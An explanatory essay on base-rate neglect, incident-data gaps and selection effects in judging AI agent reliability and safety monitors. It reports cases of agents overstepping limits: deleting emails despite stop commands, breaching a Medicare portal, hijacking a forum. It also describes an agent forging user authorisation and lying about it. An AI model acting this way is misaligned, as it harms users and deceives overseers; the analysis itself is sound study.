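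The wording of a problem also matters. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses an example about breast cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of them and for 9.6% of women without cancer. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer at 70–80%, when the correct figure is 7.8%.

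The problem is much easier in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The reader needs only the eight and the 95, because these counts already include the base rate. With problems in this form, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants used Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers.

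Natural frequencies, which express probabilities as counts, help on average, but many people still struggle with them, according to an analysis of 90 results from 30 papers in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016). *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that McDowell and Jacobs's later meta-analysis put the success rate at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people had turned the counts back into probabilities and got lost in the harder calculation. Training seems to help more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% solved the screening problem from probabilities, and 87% solved it after learning to convert the probabilities into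 counts.

### A passed test

Suppose that 5% of AI systems of some kind have a hidden flaw. Flawed systems pass a safety test 60% of the time, and sound ones always pass. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are flawed, and 30 of those pass, as do all 950 sound ones. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 3.1% (30 of 980). Concluding much more than this from the fact that every sound system passes would confuse the chance that a sound system passes with the chance that a passing system is sound.

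A passing system in this group is probably sound, but mostly because flaws were rare to begin with. If the developer gives the test the credit, it will trust the same test too much when flaws are more common. The last column of this table uses the hypothetical firm's figures for a flawed and a sound coding agent (one serious failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000):

| Share of similar systems with a flaw | Probability of a flaw after a pass | Expected serious failures per 10,000 tasks |
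|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 13% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 3.8 |

The firm breaks even at one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. If it had only this test to go on, it should drop review when the base rate is below about 14%, such as 5%, and keep it when the base rate is higher, such as 20%. Someone who considers only that the system passed would make the same decision in every row.

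Neglecting the base rate can also make people too suspicious. Suppose 5% of all systems are flawed, and 5% of sound systems fail the test by accident. Only about 30% of the systems that fail would then be flawed. A failed test would still be a good reason to investigate, since it raises the probability of a flaw sixfold. But a developer that scrapped every system that failed would mostly be scrapping sound ones.

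### An alarm that is usually wrong

Once an agent is in use, a firm may rely on an automatic monitor to flag dangerous actions for a person to check. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. How often a flag is right depends on how common dangerous actions are:

| In one million actions | If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous | If 1 in 100 is dangerous |
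|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 80 of 100 | 8,000 of 10,000 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 62% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns. If its developer tested it on a set in which half the actions were dangerous, more than 99% of its flags would be right. A customer who expected the same in use, where 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, would find that a far smaller share of the flags were right.

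Catching more of the dangerous actions would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only 2% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,500 harmless actions instead of 1 in 200.

A monitor can be well worth having even if 98% of its flags are false alarms. Suppose each action is one of the hypothetical firm's tasks, and each dangerous action would cost the firm $20,000 if nobody stopped it. A $2 check would then prevent an average loss of about $315 on a flagged action, but only about 40 cents on an unflagged one. The firm should therefore check every flagged action and no others.

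The reviewer who checks the flags sees more than 60 false alarms for every true one, and there is about a 45% chance that the first 50 flags will all be false. After such a run, the reviewer could easily decide that the monitor doesn't work and start approving flagged actions without reading them. The reviewer would be right that the next flag is probably false, but would be forgetting how much harm a dangerous action can do if it is approved. If the reviewer read only one flag in ten, chosen at random, the firm would stop 8% of dangerous actions instead of 80%.

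*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI model. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so the two seemed equally accurate. When participants started with the wrong diagnosis and the model suggested the right one, they switched 55% of the time on average with the balanced model but only 12% with the model trained mostly on dengue.

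The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the model's systematic error and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. But participants had also been told that dengue is very rare in Europe, while the cases came from an artificial dataset with equal numbers of each disease. Someone who accounted for this base rate had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis that the experiment counted as correct.

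The same model also shifted people's answers towards its own. Its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. Over time, they became more likely to choose dengue even before seeing the advice. Apparently, a model's suggestions can change people's sense of what is common even when people distrust them. The sample was small, and the analysis of base rates was exploratory. Because it concerned the base rates of diseases, it is only indirect evidence of how people use base rates to judge an AI system's reliability.

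### Incident counts without exposure

People make a related mistake when they compare incident counts without accounting for how much each system was used. Suppose one coding agent has had 40 serious incidents in 20 million tasks and another has had five in 500,000. The first has had eight times as many incidents, but its rate is two per million tasks, compared with ten per million for the second. Public incident reports seldom include usage figures, so anyone who relies on them to compare suppliers could easily choose the worse agent.

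Bar-Hillel gives a real example from road safety. In Rhode Island in 1957, more pedestrians died crossing an intersection with the signal than against it. Far more people presumably crossed with the signal, so this doesn't mean it was safer to cross against it.

A firm can misread its own log in the same way. Suppose its agent had nine serious failures in 90,000 reviewed tasks and three in 10,000 unreviewed ones. The failure rate was one in 10,000 with review and three in 10,000 without it, but a firm that looked only at the failures might conclude that review is useless, because three quarters of them happened under review. Before crediting review with the lower rate, the firm would still need to check that the two kinds of task were equally difficult.

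Since around 1980, psychologists have documented a similar bias called the *cue-density effect*, in which people judge a common cue to be a better predictor than a rare one, even when both predict equally well. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) illustrates it with a cue that appears 24 times, 18 of them with the outcome, and another that appears 8 times, 6 with the outcome. Both are right 75% of the time, but the first gives people three times as many correct predictions to remember.

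Shavit argues that this is a second kind of base-rate neglect, in which people fail to divide by how common the cue is. In the classic kind, they give too little weight to how common the outcome is. For an AI system, the cue is its use and the outcome is a failure, so people fail to divide by exposure. Shavit's theory predicts that the two errors can vary separately, so people who have learned to avoid one may still make the other, but nobody has yet tested that prediction. Other explanations of the effect are possible, including that people simply pay most attention to cases where the cue and the outcome occur together.

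### Which systems belong in the comparison?

A base rate depends on the group used to calculate it, and any system belongs to many groups. The firm could compare its agent with earlier versions, with every language-model agent it has tried, or with everything it has automated. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the *reference class problem*.

The choice can decide what the firm does. The following figures use the same two hypotheses and the same 2,000 clean tasks as before:

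| Comparison group | Flawed in the past | Probability of a flaw after 2,000 clean tasks | Expected serious failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of this agent | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4.4% | 0.5 |
| All language-model agents the firm has tried | 5 of 10 (50%) | 12% | 1.3 |
| All the firm's past automation changes | 6 of 120 (5%) | 0.7% | 0.2 |

The firm should keep reviewing if it uses the middle group and stop if it uses either of the others. Earlier versions probably resemble the new agent most, but there are only four of them. If a fifth was also flawed, the base rate would rise to 40%, just below the 42% at which the firm should keep reviewing. The 120 automation changes give a steadier figure, but most of them might be simple scripts that do the same thing every time, and the record of such scripts is weak evidence about an agent that chooses its own actions. Credibility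 weighting also needs a group average, so the firm would still have to choose a group.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects both the definition of probability as a frequency and the other main interpretations, including Bayesian ones, if they are to guide what we believe. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "The probability of a flaw, given that this is a language-model agent" and "the probability of a flaw, given that this is an automation change" are then both legitimate and don't conflict. The firm no longer has to work out which one is the true probability, but as Hájek concedes, it still has to decide which one to act on.

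One response is that a very new system has no usable comparison group. If an agent works for days at a time and its predecessors worked for minutes, the predecessors' failure rates may be almost irrelevant, and an irrelevant number can be worse than none because it looks like evidence. On this view, the firm should ignore base rates and judge the agent by its own tests and record.

But the firm still has to decide whether to drop review. If it does so after 2,000 clean tasks, it is acting as though the initial probability of a flaw was below about 42%, and if it continues reviewing, as though the probability was higher. A firm that refuses to choose a comparison group is therefore still assuming something about the prior, and it would do better to state that assumption so that others can challenge it.

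This reply shows less than it may seem to, because the decision shows only whether the firm puts the probability of a flaw above or below 42%. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), another response to Koehler, points out that a probability judgement may be indeterminate. It also distinguishes being permitted to adopt a base rate as one's own probability from being required to. A firm that can't choose between the three groups could reasonably say that the probability of a flaw is between 5% and 50%.

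With that range, the expected rate after 2,000 clean tasks is between 0.2 and 1.3 failures per 10,000, so the firm can't yet tell whether to drop review. But it may not have to settle which comparison group to use. Even if the firm started at 50%, about 325 more clean tasks, which would cost $650 to review, would bring the expected rate below break-even. So few tasks are enough only because the calculation has just two hypotheses. The conservative method would need a far longer record to reach 95% confidence, so the choice of comparison group would keep mattering for much longer.

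## Which failures reach incident data

A firm that has tried only ten coding agents has little to base a failure rate on, so it might look for more cases in public records of AI incidents, which now list thousands of failures. But those records include only failures that people noticed, wrote down and made public, and these are not typical of the rest.

### Six stages between a failure and a database

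Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel of six stages. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes some old customer records:

1. Detection: somebody has to notice that the records are missing.
2. Attribution: somebody has to work out that the agent deleted them, not a colleague or a faulty script.
3. Recording: somebody has to write down what happened, and the account has to survive.
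4. Disclosure: the account has to reach a person who will report it.
5. Capture: the people or software behind a database have to find the report.
6. Scope: the report has to fit that database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. If 70% of failures get through each stage, 0.7⁶, or about 12%, reach the database:

| Stage passed | Failures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Detection | 700 |
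| Attribution | 490 |
| Recording | 343 |
| Disclosure | 240 |
| Capture | 168 |
| Scope | 118 |

The 70% figure is invented, and the real one surely differs between kinds of failure. At 90% per stage, 53% of failures would become visible, and at 50% fewer than 2% would. If conspicuous and subtle failures were equally common, but conspicuous ones passed each stage 90% of the time and subtle ones 50%, the database would contain 34 conspicuous failures for every subtle one.

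According to Mengesha and colleagues, failures are most likely to reach incident data when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and when the victims speak English and can make themselves heard. Their examples are a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Slow and diffuse harms mostly go unrecorded. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes for years, until its owner replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

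If a coding agent wipes a database, the failure has a fair chance of becoming public. A subtle mistake in a billing program may never be noticed, and if somebody does find it a year later, they may not remember that an agent wrote the code.

### What the public databases count

Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group it into incidents. The database's definition of an incident includes "near harm" as well as harm. By mid-2026 the database listed 1,460 incidents, based on 5,866 submissions. Because 123 named contributors sent in 84% of those submissions, the count depends partly on how much time a fairly small group of people can spare.

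The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report. A small change in reporting could produce a rise of that size. In the six-stage example, raising the share of failures that gets through each stage from 70% to 75% would increase the number of visible failures by 51%, even if the total number of failures stayed the same.

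The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger database in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated events. By mid-2026 it contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story weeks later can appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

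The choice of database can therefore change a count greatly. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's database and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so an incident found in both databases counts toward only one total.

Neither database focuses on agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source and assembled 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They sorted the records by how each event came to light:

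| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that somebody found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows make up 59% of the registry, so its size largely reflects how much security researchers publish. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

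The registry's unadjusted figures can also mislead anyone deciding how much autonomy to allow, because they exaggerate the evidence for requiring approval. In the main analysis, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval for important actions, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 records about approval-gated agents came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, where harm is rare by design, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 41% and 45%. Even these adjusted figures are uncertain, because some of the subgroups contain only one or two records.

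Kumar and colleagues say that their counts do not estimate how often agents fail or which vendors are riskier. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The registry is more useful for showing what can go wrong. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known set of security tests, involve an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find. A firm that relied on those tests would learn nothing about the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, including destructive commands nobody asked for.

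Public records seldom explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, the agent's written reasoning and details of its tools, which companies usually keep private because they may be sensitive. Without this information, a firm that reads about an agent deleting a database often can't tell whether its own agent could do the same.

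### Apparent scheming reported on X

Many agent failures are too technical or too minor for the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for some of them on X (formerly Twitter), where people often post screenshots of strange behaviour by AI systems. They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience.

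The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. After the researchers excluded experiments, 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

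In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released the site, and then falsely told the user that the message had come from them.

Most of the evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour, and only one scored 8. A slightly stricter grader could have cut the total by more than half. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that incompetence may explain the more harmful cases, such as deleted databases, just as well as scheming does.

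The monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than they found. Many people who see an agent misbehave don't post about it. Professional developers may be unable to share what happened at work, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual happened. The method also misses behaviour that an agent successfully conceals from its user, which is a particular problem for detecting scheming.

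### Worse systems, more use or more attention

Three quantities determine how many failures people report:

reported failures = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures reported

The number of reported failures rises if people use AI agents more, if the agents fail more often, or if people post a larger share of the failures. If people used agents three times as much in March as in October, and the share of failures they posted rose by about 60%, the count would have risen almost fivefold with no change in the failure rate. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to reliability, for instance because owners withdrew the systems that failed.

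Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to check whether attention explained the increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. General talk about AI problems therefore grew much more slowly than credible incidents, which is some evidence that attention was not the main cause. But the comparison can't distinguish a higher failure rate from heavier use. Several popular agents came out during those months, including the open-source OpenClaw, and the researchers had no usage figures for them. They list use, reporting habits and the models' own tendencies as possible explanations, without choosing between them.

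Mengesha and colleagues did try to separate use from the failure rate, for chatbots and self-harm. They wanted to know in how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They combined figures that OpenAI had published with estimates of how many people use chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold rise |
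| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold rise |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | fall of almost half |

On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell by almost half, although the total number of harmful conversations grew. Someone looking only at the database would think the problem had become six times worse.

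The levels in the table are probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the rates at which OpenAI's models responded badly in "challenging" conversations and applied them to all conversations about self-harm. This problem affects the trend less, but the trend is also uncertain. After allowing for error in the estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% probability that the rate was rising. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

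Trends in incident data are generally more trustworthy than totals, because comparing one year with the next cancels out any bias that stays the same. But reporting of AI failures has changed over time. OpenAI, for example, changed its reporting practice during 2026.

### Failures that only the developer can see

OpenAI published reports of six incidents in September 2026, which Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes as the first under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. By 16 October, when OpenAI disclosed four more cases, it had published 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the company rated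 two of the new cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A count of the company's public incidents made in August would have missed this one. Later incidents may not have surfaced yet either, so the cluster of cases in May and June doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better afterwards. Insurers face the same delay, and they set money aside for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

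A company's own list of incidents can also have gaps. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report. Journalists may discover a failure that affects outsiders, but they are much less likely to discover one that stays within a developer's own network.

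Publishing 19 cases makes OpenAI look worse than a developer that publishes none, whatever their agents did. Suppose two developers' agents each complete 40 million tasks. The first developer's agents fail seriously 40 times, and it publishes half of those failures. The second developer's agents fail seriously 160 times, and it publishes 5%. The public sees 20 failures from the first and eight from the second, so the developer with the better agents appears to have two and a half times as many failures. Dividing by the number of tasks, the usual remedy for a misleading count, doesn't help because both developers' agents completed the same number. Kumar and colleagues see this effect in their registry, where vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible.

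A developer's silence about failures is weak evidence that its agents are reliable. If the developer would publish nothing whether or not its agents failed, its silence is equally likely either way, and by Bayes' rule a customer should not change its estimate of their reliability. Silence is informative only if the customer has reason to believe that the developer looks for failures and would publish what it found. Customers who hold published incidents against a developer also give it a reason to publish fewer.

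### Correcting for the missing failures

One approach is to calculate how far the missing failures could change the answer. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend this for comparing systems with more and less automation, using a method from the economist Charles Manski. They offer no estimates of their own, but the idea is easy to illustrate. Suppose agents without human review have *r* times as many reported failures per task as agents with review, and that up to a share *u* of the failures in either group may have gone unreported. Then:

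*r* × (1 − *u*) ≤ true ratio ≤ *r* ÷ (1 − *u*)

If the reported ratio is 3 and up to half of the failures may be missing, the true ratio is between 1.5 and 6, so review still seems to help. If up to 80% may be missing, the true ratio is between 0.6 and 15, and agents without review might fail less often. We can no longer safely conclude that review helps once more than two thirds of the failures could be missing, and in the six-stage example 88% were. These bounds need very few assumptions, but they will often be too wide to settle a decision.

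*Capture–recapture* tries to estimate how many failures are missing. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With two incident databases, the estimate is:

total failures ≈ (number in A × number in B) ÷ number in both

If database A lists 200 failures, database B lists 150 and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 500. Together the databases list 290 different failures, so 210 would be missing from both.

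The formula assumes that a failure's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's both depend heavily on the news. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 failures make the news. Database A lists 60% of those 300 and database B lists 50%, independently of each other, so A has 180, B has 150 and 90 are in both. The estimate is then 180 × 150 ÷ 90, or 300, which is the number of failures that made the news and leaves out the other 700. Kumar and colleagues likewise say of their registry that overlap between sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found. The method should work better with sources that discover failures in different ways, such as a developer's automatic monitoring and its customers' complaints, though outsiders rarely have access to either.

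A third approach is to compare the growth of incidents with the growth of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, does this for 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index averages the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. Incidents grew about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

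Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database increasingly under-reports failures because journalists lose interest in them as AI becomes routine. But under-reporting could explain all of the improvement only if the share of incidents that were reported fell about fivefold in two years. That seems like a large drop, so some of the improvement is probably real.

But it is hard to say what improved. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, and the company disclosures include accounts that developers banned, sometimes before any harm occurred. Most of the usage data come from people chatting with consumer products, so the result is only weak evidence about coding agents. Trout and colleagues also say the figures are unsuitable for estimating an absolute rate of incidents.

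### Reporting required by law

Mandatory reporting could reduce the losses at the disclosure stage and leave analysts less to correct for, but existing laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. Deadlines range from two to 15 days. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports go to the authorities, not the public. Mengesha and colleagues add that different reports go to different parts of the EU system, with nobody required to combine them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

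California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to a handful of frontier developers, covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and doesn't require public disclosure. A similarly narrow law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other AI-specific reporting mandates as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, had listed China and South Korea in November 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since the Chinese rule Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report "illegal content". Under any of these definitions, a coding agent's mistake that costs a firm $20,000 would probably go unreported.

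US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that matter to their finances, so their filings are an indirect source of information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings from before and after each incident. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

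Broader laws might not produce candid reports. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that a single system seldom works for both learning from incidents and punishing them, because people who fear a fine have a reason to keep quiet. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, runs the voluntary reporting system and can guarantee anonymity.

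Wei and Heim call that system the gold standard of its kind, but Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the system's reports can't show how often incidents happen or provide a stable trend. Compulsory reports have biases too. The maintainers of a public database of data breaches caution that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains. A new law requiring AI incident reports would cause a jump in recorded failures when it took effect, even if the systems were as reliable as before.

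## Survivorship, near misses and outcomes nobody observes

A firm can avoid many of the reporting gaps in public incident data by logging everything its agents do. But even a complete log records only what happened, so it omits the tasks people kept away from an agent and the damage that luck prevented. It also gains no new entries from an agent after the firm withdraws that agent.

### Agents that are still in use

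*Survivorship* is the selection effect that arises when failed cases drop out of the group being examined. Suppose a supplier runs 100 agents. Half have a 1% chance of a serious failure each month and the other half have a 20% chance, but nobody knows which are which. The supplier withdraws each agent after its first serious failure.

| Months in use | 1% agents left | 20% agents left | Average chance of serious failure next month |
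|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 47 | 13 | 5.1% |
| 12 | 44 | 3 | 2.4% |
| 24 | 39 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |

After six months about 60 agents remain, all with spotless records because the supplier has removed the ones that failed. A failure rate calculated from the survivors' logs will be zero, yet about three of the 60 will fail seriously in the next month.

Adding the withdrawn agents back in overstates the risk of the survivors. The full history contains about 40 serious failures in 477 agent-months, or 8.3% a month, but most of the bad agents have since been withdrawn. Their removal also halved the average risk in six months, although no individual agent improved. A supplier that updated its software during that time could easily credit the update for the drop.

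A clean record is still useful evidence about an agent that a customer picked at random at the start and then watched. Six clean months lower the chance that it is one of the bad ones from 50% to 22%. If the supplier picks an agent with a clean record to show to a customer who doesn't know the mix, the customer learns very little about the supplier's agents in general. Even if all 100 had been bad, about 26 would have got through six months without a serious failure, and the supplier could have shown the customer any of them. The customer needs to ask how many agents the supplier started with.

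### Tasks that people keep for themselves

A judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing that person before trial. In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the *selective labels* problem, because the label, the outcome an analyst wants to predict, exists only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision.

Engineers create the same gap when they choose which tasks an agent gets. Suppose that out of every 1,000 tasks, they give it 900 routine ones and keep 100 hard ones for themselves. A result counts as a failure if somebody has to redo it. The agent fails on 0.1% of the routine tasks and would fail on 5% of the hard ones. The failure rate in its log is therefore 0.1%. If they gave it all 1,000 tasks, it would fail on 5.9 of them on average, or 0.59%. Logging more routine tasks would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but no closer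 to 0.59%.

The firm could try to correct for difficulty, but engineers may hold a task back for reasons they never write down, such as a vague request. An analyst who compares only recorded features would then treat some hard tasks as routine.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some judges releasing many more defendants than others, even when cases reach them more or less at random. The lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kind of defendant that stricter judges jail. Suppose one engineer gives the agent 900 of every 1,000 tasks and sees 0.9 failures on average, while a colleague with the same mix of work gives it 950 and sees 3.4. The extra 50 tasks account for 2.5 failures, a rate of 5%. The firm would need several thousand tasks from each engineer to see this difference clearly, and it still wouldn't know how the agent would do on the 50 tasks that neither engineer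 gives it.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City. They calculated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They had to estimate this figure instead of just counting outcomes, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed.

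Unlike courts, a firm can run the agent on a random sample of the hard tasks in an isolated copy of its systems while engineers do the real work. The firm should expect about five failures in 100 such tasks, enough to show that the 0.1% failure rate doesn't apply to hard tasks.

### Mistakes that reviewers fix

Review can also keep failures out of the log. Suppose engineers catch 90% of an agent's serious mistakes and quietly repair them, and the log records only actual damage. Then:

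logged failure rate = agent's own failure rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

If reviewers catch nine in ten of the agent's serious failures, a logged rate of 1 in 10,000 means the agent's own rate is 1 in 1,000. If the hypothetical firm dropped review, it should expect about 50 serious failures a year instead of five. The extra 45 would cost it $900,000, nine times what it saved on review. The same adjustment applies to a log with no failures. After 2,000 tasks without recorded damage, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% for the agent and its reviewers together, but 1.5% for the agent alone.

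The better the reviewers are, the less the firm can learn about the agent from such a log. If they caught every mistake, the log would be clean however bad the agent was. The firm can recover the missing information by saving the agent's unedited work and counting the serious corrections reviewers make to it.

Each of those corrections is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a late intervention. Near misses are hard to interpret correctly even when a firm records them, as NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle suggests.

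### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986) describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

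A range safety officer had calculated a base rate from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. They argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

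Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle fleet had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle. That record could hardly settle the disagreement about the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. By Bayes' rule, the record should have raised the odds in favour of the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.3.

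The condition of the seals was more informative. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings or blown past them, which the design did not allow for. Officials took the safe return of those flights as a reason to accept the same damage again. In one case, the erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut one full radius deep, they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

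NASA also predicted erosion with a mathematical model. The model was a curve fitted to data rather than derived from an understanding of the seals, and some of the data points were twice the predicted value. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible, even if the model was otherwise right.

Suppose, using invented figures, that O-rings eroded on one flight in three. For the total risk of disaster to be as low as the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, erosion could lead to disaster on at most one in about 33,000 flights with eroded seals. Eight flights on which eroded seals held would be far too few to justify that belief.

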